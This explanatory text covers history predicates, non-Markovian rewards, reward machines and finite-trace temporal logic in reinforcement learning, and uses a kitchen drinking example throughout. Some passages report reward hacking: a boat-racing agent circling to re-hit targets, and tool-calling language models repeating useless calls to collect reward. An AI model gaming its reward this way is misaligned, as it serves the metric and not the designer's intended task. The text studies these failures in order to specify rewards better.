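# Specifying and learning predicates over an agent's history in reinforcement learning

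## Rewards, histories and the drinking example

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns to act by trial and error. The agent might be a robot, a program that plays a game, or a language model that calls software tools. After each action it receives a number called the reward, and a learning algorithm adjusts its behaviour to make the total reward as large as possible. Whoever sets up the problem defines the task by choosing the reward.

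In the standard formulation, the reward at each moment depends only on the current situation, the agent's action and the situation that follows. Many tasks fit this formulation badly because success depends on what happened earlier. *Decision-Theoretic Planning with non-Markovian Rewards* (Thiébaux, Gretton and colleagues, 2011) gives the example of a care robot that should make sure a patient takes a pill exactly once every eight hours. Whether the patient should take a pill now depends on whether they have already had one in that period, which the current situation may not show.

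A condition of this kind is a history predicate, a function that returns true or false for every possible record of what the agent has done so far. Engineers can write one by hand, in a formal logic or as a small state machine, or fit one to examples of behaviour that people have labelled. Both methods start from the same few definitions.

### The decision process

The usual model of an agent in its environment is the Markov decision process, or MDP. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, define it by five ingredients:

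- a finite set S of states, each a description of the environment at one moment;
- a finite set A of actions;
- transition probabilities p(s′ | s, a), which give the chance of landing in state s′ after action a in state s;
- a reward function r(s, a, s′), which assigns a number to each such step;
- a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less.

Under the Markov assumption, the present state contains enough information that knowing the past doesn't help predict the future (Boutilier, Dean and Hanks, 2011, *Decision-Theoretic Planning*). A reward of the form r(s, a, s′) is Markovian in the same sense, because it depends only on the current state, the action and the next state. A reward that also depends on what came before them is non-Markovian.

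A policy is the agent's rule for acting. In an ordinary MDP, it gives the probability of each action in each state. The return of an episode is the discounted sum of its rewards, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on, and an optimal policy has the highest expected return. If γ is 0.9, a reward of 1 on the first step adds 1 to the return, and the same reward two steps later adds 0.81.

A history is the sequence of states and actions from the start of an episode to the present step. Rens, Raskin and colleagues (2020) write it as s₀a₀s₁a₁…sₖ in *Online Learning of Non-Markovian Reward Models*. A rollout is one recorded episode of an agent acting in its environment.

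Histories contain a great deal of detail that has no bearing on the task, so researchers usually describe them through propositions. A proposition is a basic yes-or-no fact about a single step, such as "the agent swallows water now". The labelling function L(s, a, s′) returns the set of propositions that hold at a given step. Applied to a history one step at a time, it produces a sequence of such sets, and this sequence is the trace. (Usage varies. Rens and colleagues speak of an observation trace, while De Giacomo, Favorito and colleagues, in *Temporal Logic Monitoring Rewards via Transducers*, use "trace" for the sequence of states and actions itself.)

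### The kitchen

Suppose an agent stands at a kitchen counter with an empty cup. It has four actions: fill the cup, drink from it, empty it into the sink, and walk to the door. Every action works every time, one drink empties the cup, and the episode ends when the agent reaches the door. The state records only where the agent is and whether the cup is full, so there are four states.

Here are two histories.

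| Step | First agent | Second agent | State afterwards, for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | fills the cup | fills the cup | at the counter, cup full |
| 2 | drinks | pours the water away | at the counter, cup empty |
| 3 | walks to the door | walks to the door | at the door, cup empty |

"Has drunk water" is true of the first agent and false of the second, but both end at the door with an empty cup, so any function of the final state gives them the same value. Including the earlier states doesn't help, because the two agents pass through exactly the same states and differ only in their second action.

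The traces distinguish the two histories if someone has chosen suitable propositions, such as "the agent swallows water now" and "the agent is at the door now". With these, the first history yields an empty set, then a set containing the swallowing proposition, then a set containing the door proposition. The second yields two empty sets, then a set containing the door proposition.

### What a Markovian reward can do here

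A Markovian reward can still depend on drinking, because drinking happens in a single step. A designer can assign a reward of 1 to the step that goes from a full cup to an empty one by the action "drink", and 0 to every other step. With γ at 0.9, the first history then has a return of 0.9 and the second a return of 0.

A Markovian reward cannot express two other rules. One is to reward only the first drink. The second drink has the same state, action and next state as the first, so it must get the same reward. The other is to reward the agent at the door only if it has drunk. The step from "counter, cup empty" to "door, cup empty" is identical whether or not the agent has drunk, so the reward must be the same.

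If every drink is rewarded, the optimal policy for a learning agent is to keep drinking and never go to the door. An agent that drinks once and leaves collects 0.9, while one that stays and repeats the cycle of filling and drinking collects 0.9 + 0.729 + 0.590 and so on, which converges to about 4.74.

An obvious patch is to add a bonus for reaching the door. It fails, and a short calculation shows that no choice of numbers would rescue it. Let x be the discounted reward from one cycle of filling and drinking (0.9 above, though x may also include a charge for using the tap), and let D be the reward for walking from the counter to the door with an empty cup. From the start, the returns are:

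- leave at once: D
- drink once, then leave: x + γ²D
- drink twice, then leave: x + γ²x + γ⁴D

The first drink therefore adds x − (1 − γ²)D to the return, and the second adds γ² times that amount. Both gains have the same sign, so if the first drink is worth having, so is the second, and by the same reasoning the third. When x is 0.9, the threshold is a door bonus of about 4.74. Below it the agent drinks forever, above it the agent leaves without drinking, and exactly at it every number of drinks is equally good. No Markovian reward in this kitchen makes exactly one drink the single best choice.

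The policy has the same problem as the reward. After one drink, the agent is back in its starting state, at the counter with an empty cup. A deterministic policy that depends only on the state must choose the same action both times, so the agent either never starts drinking or never stops.

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) considers three ways to define a task: a set of acceptable policies, an ordering of policies, and an ordering of trajectories (sequences of states and actions of a fixed length). It proves that each way allows tasks that no Markovian reward can express. In one example, an agent on a grid should always move in the same direction, whichever direction that is. The state is the agent's position, and no Markovian reward ranks the four constant policies strictly above all others. A smaller example has two states and two actions, and the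 agent must choose a different action in each state. Any reward that makes both acceptable policies optimal also makes the two unacceptable ones optimal. The kitchen example is an ordering of trajectories in which one drink ranks above both none and two.

Abel and colleagues also found such failures among randomly drawn tasks. For each setting they tried, they drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no Markovian reward. They also give a polynomial-time algorithm, based on linear programming, that decides whether a given task in a given finite environment has such a reward and constructs one if so. Their impossibility proof relies on counterexamples, so it does not identify in general which tasks fail. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) gives necessary and sufficient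 conditions for three particular ways of ordering policies.

### Agents that kept drinking

The best-known real case is an agent that OpenAI trained on the boat-racing game CoastRunners, in which players score by hitting targets along the course and get no direct reward for progress around it. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) reports that the boat found a lagoon where it could turn in circles and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, but still scored on average 20 percent more than human players. The reappearing targets correspond to the refilled cup. DeepMind (2020) points out that the reward for hitting targets had changed the optimal policy to going in circles. On that account, the learning algorithm worked correctly, and better training on the same reward would only have made the agent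 better at circling.

More recent examples come from language models that call tools such as search engines. *Learn the Ropes, Then Trust the Wins* (2025) describes a training method that gives a reward of 0.1 for each valid turn of tool calls, up to a maximum of 1 per episode. The limit is meant to stop the model from collecting more reward by repeating meaningless calls. It is also a rule about the history, since the eleventh valid turn gets no reward only because ten came before it. *OpenReward* (2025) describes rewarding tool use only if the model's final judgement is correct. This has much the same form as rewarding the agent at the door only if it has drunk, since the reward depends on two facts from different steps. Without this condition the model searched too much, and when only the final outcome was rewarded it searched lazily.

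A third case shows that a model can learn to repeat actions that earn no reward if they also carry no penalty. In the chemistry tasks of *One Policy Is Enough* (2026), one version of the reward measured how many of the necessary tool calls the model had made and did not penalize any others. The model made 18.33 calls per question when only 3.15 were needed. About half were repeats, and 97 percent of episodes used up the permitted calls without reaching an answer. When the reward also took account of unnecessary calls, the average was within 0.1 of the number needed.

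The language model case differs from the kitchen example because a language model usually has the transcript of its episode in its context. Its policy can therefore already depend on the history, so only the reward needed repair, whereas the kitchen agent needs repairs to both its policy and its reward.

### One remembered bit

The standard solution is to add to the state whatever part of the history the reward depends on. In the kitchen this is a single bit, which starts at 0, changes to 1 when the agent drinks, and stays at 1 until the episode ends. Adding it increases the number of states from four to eight. The two agents at the door are now in different states, because the bit is 1 for the agent that drank and 0 for the other.

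Both of the missing payments become ordinary Markovian rewards over the larger state. To pay for the first drink only, the designer rewards the step on which the bit changes. To pay at the door only if the agent has drunk, the designer rewards arrival with the bit at 1. Under this second reward, filling, drinking and walking out has a return of 0.81. A second drink would delay the payment and cut the return to about 0.66, and pouring the water away and leaving would earn nothing. So the optimal agent drinks once and goes. (Payment for the first drink alone does not have this effect. After that drink the agent has nothing more to gain, and no reason either to refill the cup or to leave.)

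The agent must be able to read the bit. If the designer computes the reward from the bit but the policy depends only on place and cup, the agent cannot tell the start of the episode from the moment after its drink. Toro Icarte and colleagues likewise say that an agent trained with a reward machine, a finite-state machine that holds this sort of memory, should choose its actions by the machine's state as well as the environment's.

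*Rewarding Behaviors* (Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove, 1996) gave the first formal treatment of non-Markovian rewards in decision processes. It defined a decision process with non-Markovian reward, or NMRDP, as an MDP whose reward function takes a whole history as input, and it let policies map histories to actions. The paper cites earlier studies of goals that extend over time, and a 1995 paper by Boutilier and Puterman that added variables to the state to reward an agent for answering simple requests. Its new contributions were a general definition and an algorithm that automatically constructs the enlarged MDP from rewards attached to formulas of a temporal logic.

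They also describe the kitchen problem in general terms. If an agent receives a reward in every state where some goal G holds, it has an incentive to maintain G constantly, whereas the designer may only have wanted G to come about once. They define histories as sequences of states, without actions. The two agents' states never differ in the kitchen above, so histories could distinguish the agents only if the state also recorded the act of swallowing on the step when it occurs.

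Thiébaux and colleagues adapt the 1996 definition to set out the conditions the enlarged process must meet to replace the original. Each enlarged state corresponds to one original state and offers the same actions, the transition probabilities agree, and every sequence of states earns the same rewards in both processes. Standard algorithms can then find an optimal policy for the enlarged MDP, which translates directly into an optimal history-dependent policy for the original problem. Their worked example has two states and a reward for the first time a proposition p becomes true. The equivalent MDP has four states, only one of which carries a reward.

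Bacchus and colleagues point out that storing the entire history in the state makes the number of states grow exponentially with the length of the episode. They add that, with no limit on length, this approach would require an unbounded record even for "G has held at some time", which one bit is enough to decide. Much of the difficulty in practice is finding a small summary that still determines the reward, and predicates differ in how much memory they need.

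Whether a reward is Markovian also depends on what the state description includes. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards* (Gaon and Brafman, 2019) gives the example of a reward for bringing coffee only if someone asked for it earlier and has not yet been served. This reward is non-Markovian if the state records only current requests and deliveries. In the drinking example, if the kitchen's state included the contents of the agent's stomach, the current state might be enough to determine whether the agent "has drunk water".

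## What a predicate over a history is

The kitchen task needed one bit of memory because success depended on one fact about the past. Other tasks need more, and for some, no fixed amount is enough. To measure how much memory a task needs, we first have to define exactly what kind of thing "has drunk water" is.

Let H be the set of all finite histories s₀a₀s₁a₁…sₖ that can occur in an environment. A history predicate is a function f: H → {true, false}. It has a value at every step of an episode, because the rollout up to that step is itself a history. For the first agent in the kitchen, "has drunk water" is false at the start, false after filling, true after drinking and still true at the door. For the second agent it is false throughout. The function is also defined on histories that nobody has recorded yet, so it can classify new behaviour.

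### States, events, rewards and preferences

A state property, such as "the cup is empty", is a history predicate that depends only on the history's final state. Some history predicates are not state properties, because they take different values on two histories that end in the same state, as with the two kitchen histories.

An event such as "the agent swallows water now" depends on a single step. In the first rollout, it is true at step 2 and false again at step 3, whereas the predicate "has drunk water" becomes true at step 2 and stays true. The two are easy to confuse because English uses "drank" for both. The designer who rewarded every drink was rewarding the event when the task called for the predicate, so the agent never left the counter.

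A predicate does not determine how large the reward is or when the agent receives it. Two options from the previous section are to give a reward once, when "has drunk water" becomes true, and to give it at the door if the predicate is true. A third is to give a reward of 1 after every step on which the predicate holds. With γ at 0.9, an agent that fills, drinks and leaves then collects 0.9 + 0.81 = 1.71, while one that drinks and stays in the kitchen forever collects 9. The predicate is the same in all three cases, but drinking once and leaving is the best plan only when the reward is given at the door.

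Conversely, a history-based reward with finitely many values splits into predicates, one for each value ("the reward now is 1", "the reward now is 0"). *Detecting Hidden Triggers* (Hyde and Santos, 2024) notes that an ordinary automaton only accepts or rejects, so a complex reward needs several automata, while a single reward machine can output all the values.

A predicate is true or false of a single rollout, whereas a preference compares two. Someone may prefer a rollout in which the agent at least filled the cup to one in which it walked straight out, even though the agent drank in neither. Preferences can also rank rollouts on many levels (three drinks over two, two over one), which a single predicate can't do.

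### How much a predicate must remember

Two agents with different pasts could do exactly the same things from now on. If some such shared future would make the predicate true of one agent and false of the other, any device that computes the predicate must already distinguish their pasts. Otherwise, it can discard the difference.

John Myhill and Anil Nerode turned this idea into a theorem in 1957. Call two histories h and h′ equivalent if f(hc) = f(h′c) for every continuation c, including the empty one. A finite automaton can compute the predicate if and only if the number of equivalence classes is finite, and the smallest such automaton has one machine state per class. The theorem applies to strings of symbols, so the counts below are for traces and assume that drinks, coffees and exercise can come in any order and number.

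| Predicate | What to remember | Classes |
|---|---|---|
| has ever drunk | whether a drink has occurred | 2 |
| has drunk since last exercising | whether a drink has occurred since then | 2 or 3 |
| has drunk exactly once | no drinks, one, or more | 3 |
| has drunk at least three times | no drinks, one, two, or more | 4 |
| has drunk within the last ten steps | steps since the last drink, up to ten | 11 |
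| has drunk more water than coffee | the difference between the two counts | infinitely many |

The predicate "has ever drunk" divides histories into two classes, those with a drink and those without one. The empty continuation separates any history in one class from any history in the other. No continuation separates two histories without a drink, since it adds a drink to both or to neither.

The definition of "has drunk since last exercising" must cover agents that have never exercised. If the start of the episode counts as the last exercise, one bit is enough, which drinking sets and exercising clears. If the predicate should stay false until the agent first exercises, there are three classes of history, because a drink makes the predicate true for an agent that has just exercised but leaves it false for one that never has.

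For the predicate "the agent has drunk at least three times", histories with zero, one and two drinks are in different classes. One more drink makes the predicate true for a history with two drinks, but not for a history with fewer. Two more drinks make it true for a history with one drink, but not for a history with none. After the third drink, no future can make the predicate false, so all histories with three or more drinks share a class. The same argument gives n + 1 classes for "at least n times".

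The predicate "more water than coffee" depends on the number of waters minus the number of coffees. Suppose two histories have differences d and e, where d is larger. Adding d − 1 coffees to both histories if d is positive, or 1 − d waters if it is not, brings the first difference to 1 and the second to 0 or below. The predicate is then true of the first history and false of the second, so histories with different differences belong to different classes. Since there are infinitely many possible differences, no finite automaton can compute the predicate.

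A standard reward machine has the same limit. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) describes such machines as equivalent in expressive power to regular expressions, the patterns programmers use to search text. *Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language* (2025) surveys extensions with more memory. Some add counting or numerical quantities, and pushdown reward machines add a stack, which returns the latest entry first. A counter or a stack could keep the running difference between waters and coffees.

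The environment can also reduce the number of memory states needed by ruling out some continuations. If the kitchen holds only two cups of water, "has drunk at least three times" is never true and needs no memory. If episodes last at most 100 steps and allow at most one drink per step, the number of waters minus the number of coffees lies between −100 and 100, so 201 values are enough. For the same reason, the correct machine may not be unique. *Joint Inference of Reward Machines and Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) notes that several reward machines can encode the same reward function, since they need to agree only on the label sequences that the environment permits.

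### What counts as drinking

All these counts treated "the agent swallows water now" as given. A predicate defined through propositions combines two functions. The labelling function L determines what counts as drinking at each step, and g maps the resulting trace to true or false. The predicate is then f(h) = g(L(h)), where L(h) is the trace of the history h. Most disputes about whether somebody has drunk water are about L rather than g.

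Tea is almost entirely water, so a strict designer and a lenient one can disagree about whether drinking it counts as drinking water. They will label some steps differently, but they can use the same two-state automaton because "has ever drunk" still has two classes.

The length of a time step affects whether the labelling function L can distinguish a drink from a sip that the agent spits out. If one step spans the whole sip, L can take the outcome into account. With shorter steps, water enters the mouth on one step and the agent swallows or spits on a later one. If the sensors register only sips and spits, the designer has to define a drink as a sip with no spit soon after it. Drinking is then itself a predicate over a short stretch of history, so the boundary between L and g is partly the designer's choice.

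In ordinary speech, someone who picks up the wrong glass and drinks water by accident has still drunk water. A predicate that counts only deliberate drinks is harder to specify, because two agents can pass through the same states and take the same actions while one intends to drink water and the other believes the glass holds gin. No function of their histories can distinguish them unless the states include information about what each agent believes.

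The proposition "the agent swallows water now" is true when a swimmer swallows a mouthful of pool water, though few people would say that the swimmer has had a drink. The proposition was meant to represent drinking in the everyday sense, and it does so in a kitchen but not in a pool. A designer can fix this within L by also requiring that the agent isn't swimming at that step.

A drink that nobody observed still makes the predicate true, because f takes the history as its input and not a recording of it. The difficulty is one of evidence. If drinking and pouring look the same on video, no function of the video agrees with f on both rollouts, and a careful person labelling the video will sometimes be wrong. (How to detect the drink from sensor data is a later subject.)

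The structure over time can be vague too. "Has drunk recently" is undefined until someone chooses a window, and a window of k steps needs k + 1 classes, so the choice also determines how much memory the predicate needs. Counting drinks requires deciding whether a glass finished after a pause is one drink or two, which matters for "has drunk at least three times" but not for "has ever drunk".

How much a doubtful event affects the answer depends on g. One clear glass of water makes "has ever drunk" permanently true, whether or not the tea counts. But for "more water than coffee", a single doubtful sip decides the answer when the other drinks are tied.

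### Putting the bit in the state

Adding one bit to the state fixed the kitchen example, so history predicates might seem unnecessary once a designer puts the right bits in the state.

This claim is correct for learning algorithms. *Skill Machines* (2022) relies on it to run standard methods such as Q-learning (which estimates the value of each action in each state) on pairs of environment state and machine state.

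As a claim about specification, it assumes that the specification is already done. Somebody has to know that drinking matters and pouring doesn't, decide whether tea and spat-out sips count, and write the rule that sets the bit at the right step. Doing this defines the history predicate, because the bit's value is f(h) and its update rule is the two-state automaton.

Hyde and Santos mention two ways to avoid choosing the bit by hand. Mnih and colleagues, who trained agents on Atari games, put several consecutive frames into the state. Other researchers used recurrent networks, which carry a learned summary from step to step. A stack of frames no longer includes the drink once it is older than the oldest frame. A recurrent network could remember the drink, but Hyde and Santos object that such models obscure how the reward depends on the past.

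They also criticize most earlier work on learning reward machines for assuming that the propositions and the labelling function are already available. Their method starts from conflicts in the data, where two steps have the same state, action and next state but different rewards. In the kitchen, the walk to the door would earn 1 in one rollout and 0 in another. Such a conflict proves that the state is missing information that affects the reward, though many bits could explain the conflict.

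A designer also can't solve the problem by having the state record everything that might matter, because ten independent yes-or-no facts multiply the number of states by 1,024. Abel and colleagues left history-based rewards out of their study partly for a similar reason.

### What each formalism can express

Theorems about expressive power depend on the definition of a task. Two of the three definitions in Abel and colleagues, sets of acceptable policies and orderings of policies, cover only deterministic policies that choose actions from the current state alone. In the four-state kitchen, no such policy drinks once and leaves, so the task cannot be expressed under either definition.

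The results also depend on what it means for a reward to express a set of acceptable policies. In the strict sense, all the acceptable policies must tie for best. In a looser sense, they may differ in value, provided each does better than every unacceptable one. For example, suppose an environment has two states and two actions, and every policy is acceptable except the one that chooses the second action in both states. Giving a lower reward for the second action expresses this set in the looser sense, but no Markovian reward expresses it in the strict sense.

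One of the counterexamples is weak because it requires a reward to distinguish two policies that differ only in a state the agent never reaches. Stronger ones include tasks that no reward can express even if the designer may also choose the discount factor, and others that no reward can express even if the designer may choose the transition probabilities. A task can also have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them.

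*On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams et al., 2023) defines a task as a ranking of all policies, deterministic or randomized, that choose actions based only on the current state. Ties are allowed. One formalism can express another if, in every finite environment, it can produce every ranking that the other can. The paper compares 17 formalisms, four of which matter here, including linear temporal logic (LTL), whose formulas describe the order of events with operators such as "eventually" and "until". All trajectories are defined as infinite.

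| Formalism | What the designer supplies | Value of a policy |
|---|---|---|
| Markovian reward | r(s, a, s′) and γ | expected discounted return |
| Reward machine | machine states, rules for moving between them, a Markovian reward for each move, and γ | expected discounted return |
| LTL | a formula that is true or false of each trajectory | probability that the formula is true |
| Function of trajectories | any function from trajectories to real numbers | expected value of the function |

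A reward machine can express every Markovian reward, since a machine with one state is a Markovian reward. It can also express some tasks that no Markovian reward can, such as the earlier one in which the agent must choose a different action in each of two states. Suppose every action leads to the other state. A reward machine that records the previous action and gives a reward of 1 whenever the current action differs ranks the acceptable policies above the rest. So does an LTL formula that requires each action to be followed by the other action.

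LTL and reward machines can each express something the other cannot. In the example that favours LTL, the agent must never enter a certain state, and each policy enters it with its own probability α at each step. The formula "never enter" is true with probability 1 if α is 0, and with probability 0 if α is any larger, because the agent is then certain to enter the state eventually. LTL therefore ranks the safe policy first and all the others equal. A reward machine cannot reproduce this ranking, because discounting makes the distant future count for almost nothing, so a policy's value changes continuously with α. If all the unsafe policies have the same value, the safe policy must have that value too.

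This difference matters less for predicates over finite histories. In an episode of N steps, the chance of never entering is (1 − α)ᴺ, which is continuous in α, so the counterexample no longer works. It is also debatable whether anyone would want a ranking that treats a one-in-a-million risk of entry per step as no better than certain entry.

The example that favours reward machines applies to every history predicate. With one state and three actions, there are three policies that always choose the same action. Each produces a single trajectory, and a formula is either true or false of that trajectory, so it can divide the policies into at most two groups. Rewards of 1, 0 and −1 for the three actions rank all three policies. Similarly, no single predicate can rank three drinks above two and two above one.

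Functions of trajectories include both formalisms, because a formula's truth value and a reward machine's discounted sum are each functions of the trajectory. Subramani and colleagues prove that an ordinary Markovian return is as expressive as functions of trajectories if the designer may apply an arbitrary function to it. The proof gives every possible step its own reward and makes γ so small that no two trajectories have the same return. The return then works like a number in which each digit stands for one step. The kitchen has 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 combinations of state, action and next state, so γ would have to be below 1/64. Subramani and colleagues acknowledge that this construction requires infinite precision, and they suspect that the most expressive formalisms in their comparison are intractable to optimize in general.

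Some goals cannot be expressed as a function of trajectories. For example, an agent might be required to drink in at least half of its episodes, with no extra credit for drinking more often. If a function gives episodes with a drink a higher value, raising their share from 50 to 90 percent also raises the expected value. The goal concerns the policy, so no single history satisfies or violates it.

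This goal also conflicts with independence, a standard axiom of rational choice that requires a preference between two options to hold when both are mixed with the same third option. A person with this goal prefers drinking in 50 percent of episodes to drinking in 40 percent. If each option is mixed evenly with never drinking, the rates become 25 and 20 percent, and the person no longer prefers either. Subramani and colleagues show that, when only finitely many trajectories are possible, a ranking based on trajectory probabilities must violate independence or a second axiom, continuity, if no function of trajectories can produce it. They wonder whether anything more expressive than such a function is worth having.

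The restriction to policies that choose by the current state alone matters for the kitchen, because the task needs a policy with memory. The results showing that one formalism cannot express another still hold for policies with memory, but some of the results showing that one can express another fail. For example, suppose two agents each fill the cup and then drink or pour with equal chance. The first leaves if it drank, and the second leaves if it poured. An agent that stays keeps filling and pouring forever. At each moment, the two agents have the same probability of taking each kind of step, so any objective that depends only on those probabilities gives them the same value. But a reward machine that gives a reward at the door if the agent has drunk gives the first agent an expected return of 0.405 and the second 0.

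## Writing the predicate in temporal logic

Once a designer has chosen the propositions for a history predicate, they still have to specify g, the function from traces to true or false. Temporal logic is a compact way to write g. Linear temporal logic began as a language for specifying concurrent programs, and its formulas describe runs that never end. Episodes usually end, so most work on logical rewards uses LTLf, a finite-trace version that De Giacomo and Vardi define in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*.

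### The operators

An LTLf formula starts from propositions such as *drink* (short for "the agent swallows water now") and combines them with "not" (¬), "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and two temporal operators. Every formula is true or false at each step i of a trace:

- A proposition is true at step i if it belongs to the set that the labelling function returns there.
- X φ ("next φ") is true at i if the trace has a step i + 1 and φ is true at that step.
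- φ U ψ ("φ until ψ") is true at i if ψ is true at i or at some later step, and φ is true at every step from i up to, but not including, that one.

Two abbreviations cover most everyday use. F φ ("eventually φ") stands for "true U φ", so it holds if φ is true now or at some later step. G φ ("always φ") stands for ¬F¬φ, so it holds if φ is true now and at every later step. A trace satisfies a formula if the formula is true at step 1.

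These operators all look forward, whereas "has drunk" looks back. De Giacomo, Di Stasio and colleagues review a logic with the mirror-image operators, which look back, in *Pure-Past Linear Temporal and Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*. The formula φ S ψ ("φ since ψ") is true at step i if ψ is true at some step j ≤ i and φ is true at every step after j, up to and including i. O φ ("once φ") stands for "true S φ", so it holds if φ is true now or was true before. A trace satisfies a past formula if the formula is true at the last step.

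Suppose the kitchen agent can also exercise, and that it fills the cup, drinks, exercises, refills the cup, drinks again and leaves. The table illustrates the operators by giving the value of five formulas at every step.

| Formula | 1: – | 2: drink | 3: exercise | 4: – | 5: drink | 6: door | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| has drunk: O drink | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes, from step 6 |
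| has drunk: F drink | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | yes, from step 1 |
| drinks before leaving: ¬door U drink | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | yes, from step 1 |
| has drunk since last exercising: ¬exercise S drink | no | yes | no | no | yes | yes | yes, from step 6 |
| drinks exactly once: ¬drink U (drink ∧ ¬X F drink) | no | no | yes | yes | yes | no | no, from step 1 |

The first two rows differ at steps 1 and 6 but give the same verdict. O drink describes the trace so far and F drink describes the trace from here on, so they agree when each covers the whole finished trace. During an episode, only O drink matches the English meaning of "has drunk".

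In this kitchen, "drinks before leaving", written ¬door U drink, always has the same truth value as F drink because the episode ends when the agent goes through the door. If the agent could leave and come back, an episode in which it drank only after coming back would satisfy F drink but not ¬door U drink.

The fourth formula uses the reading where the start of the episode counts as the last exercise. For the other reading, a designer must add "∧ O exercise". Mistakes like this are easy to make, and whether to learn the predicate instead depends partly on how reliably people read and write such formulas.

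In the last row, the part in brackets matches a drink with no drink after it, and "¬drink U" requires that no drink come before it. The formula is true at step 3 because exactly one drink remains from there on, and false at step 1 because two remain.

A formula can change its meaning between infinite and finite runs. Over an infinite run, G F drink means that the agent drinks infinitely often. On a finite trace, F drink must also be true at the last step, and since no step follows, the agent must drink there. The formula therefore means only that the last step is a drink, as De Giacomo and Vardi point out. No kitchen episode that ends at the door satisfies it. F G drink has the same meaning on a finite trace.

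### Checking a formula while the agent acts

Past formulas are easy to update at each step. O drink is true now if the agent drinks now or if O drink was true one step ago. ¬exercise S drink is true now if the agent drinks now, or if the formula was true one step ago and the agent is not exercising now. A program needs to remember one bit for each past operator. For O drink, this is the bit that repaired the kitchen reward.

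With a future formula, the program instead rewrites the formula after each step into whatever the rest of the episode still has to satisfy. The technique is known as progression, and it uses a few rules:

- A proposition becomes true or false, according to the current step.
- X φ becomes φ, together with the condition that another step follows.
- φ U ψ becomes ψ′ ∨ (φ′ ∧ (φ U ψ)), where the primes mark parts that the program has already rewritten. Either ψ is satisfied now, or φ is and the obligation carries over.
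- F φ becomes φ′ ∨ F φ, and G φ becomes φ′ ∧ G φ.

If an F or U formula is still unresolved when the episode ends, it counts as false, while an unresolved G formula counts as true.

On the trace above, the formula for "drinks exactly once" carries over unchanged after step 1, because with no drink the bracketed part is false and the part before the U is true. At step 2 the agent drinks, so what remains is ¬F drink, or equivalently G ¬drink, which means no more drinks from here on. Steps 3 and 4 leave this unchanged. The drink at step 5 turns it into "false", and no later step can change that.

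Part-way through an episode, a formula's truth value may still change. De Giacomo and colleagues, in their paper on monitoring rewards, classify a formula as temporarily true, temporarily false, permanently true or permanently false. "Drinks exactly once" is temporarily false at the start, temporarily true after one drink and permanently false after two. "Has drunk" is temporarily false until the first drink and permanently true afterwards. "Has drunk since last exercising" can switch between temporarily true and temporarily false throughout the episode. A designer can attach a different reward to each case, for example by penalizing the agent only when the formula is permanently false.

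### From formula to automaton

Rewriting "drinks exactly once" produced only three formulas: the original, G ¬drink and "false". Making each formula a machine state, with the rewriting rules as transitions, gives an automaton. Its accepting states are those whose formula counts as true when the episode ends, here only G ¬drink. The automaton has three states because "has drunk exactly once" divides histories into three classes. The same procedure works for any LTLf formula, provided that the program detects when two differently written formulas are equivalent. Otherwise it might keep adding states forever.

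The number of machine states can be very large in the worst case. The general translation that De Giacomo and colleagues describe has three stages. The first produces an alternating automaton, which can follow several states at once and require either one or all of them to accept. Its size is proportional to the length of the formula. The second stage removes the "all" branches and the third removes the "one" branches, and each can increase the size exponentially. Five alternating states could become 2⁵ = 32 after the second stage and 2³², about 4.3 billion, after the third.

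For past formulas, the worst case is a single exponential, partly because n remembered bits have at most 2ⁿ combinations. Past and future formulas can express the same predicates, but translating one kind into the other can itself take an enormous amount of computation. Designers therefore benefit from the smaller worst case only if they write the predicate in the past form from the start, as one naturally would for "has drunk since last exercising".

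Some short descriptions need many automaton states. "Drank on the tenth step from the end" needs 1,024, while "drank within the last ten steps" needs only 11. The first needs so many because the episode could stop at any moment, so the automaton must remember whether the agent drank on each of the last ten steps.

Formulas for common tasks avoid this because they mostly describe progress through a list. In one task from *Getting to school on time* (Braun, 2021), an agent on a slippery frozen lake must collect three ropes in order and then reach a friend. The formula nests four "eventually" operators, and five machine states are enough, one for each number of subgoals completed. Adding something to avoid requires one more machine state, for failure. Size becomes a problem when the subgoals can be completed in any order, since the automaton must then record which ones are done. Three errands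 in any order need 8 machine states, and ten need 1,024.

### An even number of drinks

No LTLf formula expresses "has drunk an even number of times", although an automaton with only two states can track it. One state stands for even and the other for odd, and each drink moves the automaton from one to the other.

De Giacomo and Vardi explain that LTLf has exactly the expressive power of first-order logic over finite traces, and so of counter-free automata. In a counter-free automaton, repeating the same input can't move the machine around a loop of two or more states. The even–odd automaton has such a loop, because each drink moves it from one state to the other. A counter-free automaton can still count up to a threshold, because a machine that counts to three stays in its last state once it gets there. A formula can therefore express "exactly four drinks", but any given formula can't distinguish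 N drinks from N + 1 once N is large enough. Parity depends on that difference however large N is, so LTLf can't express it.

If an episode allows at most four drinks, the designer can write "none, or exactly two, or exactly four". This works, but the formula gets longer as the limit rises. The general repair is a richer logic called LDLf, which allows regular expressions inside the temporal operators. An even number of drinks is then the pattern

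((¬drink)*; drink; (¬drink)*; drink)*; (¬drink)*

where the semicolon means "followed by" and the star means "any number of times, including none". LDLf can describe every finite automaton, and De Giacomo and Vardi prove that deciding whether a formula is satisfiable belongs to the same complexity class as for LTLf. "More water than coffee" is still beyond it, since no finite automaton computes that predicate. The gap in LTLf matters equally to a person who writes formulas and to an algorithm that infers them from data, because neither can find a formula that doesn't exist.

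### Runs that never end

The kitchen agent may never walk to the door, so its run may last forever. Designers can use the original LTL for such runs, but learning becomes harder to guarantee. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2023) explain in *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-learning Objectives Are Pac-learnable* that the usual objectives of reinforcement learning, such as discounted return and total reward over a fixed number of steps, are "probably approximately correct" learnable. This means that some algorithm finds a near-optimal policy with high probability from a finite amount of experience and computation.

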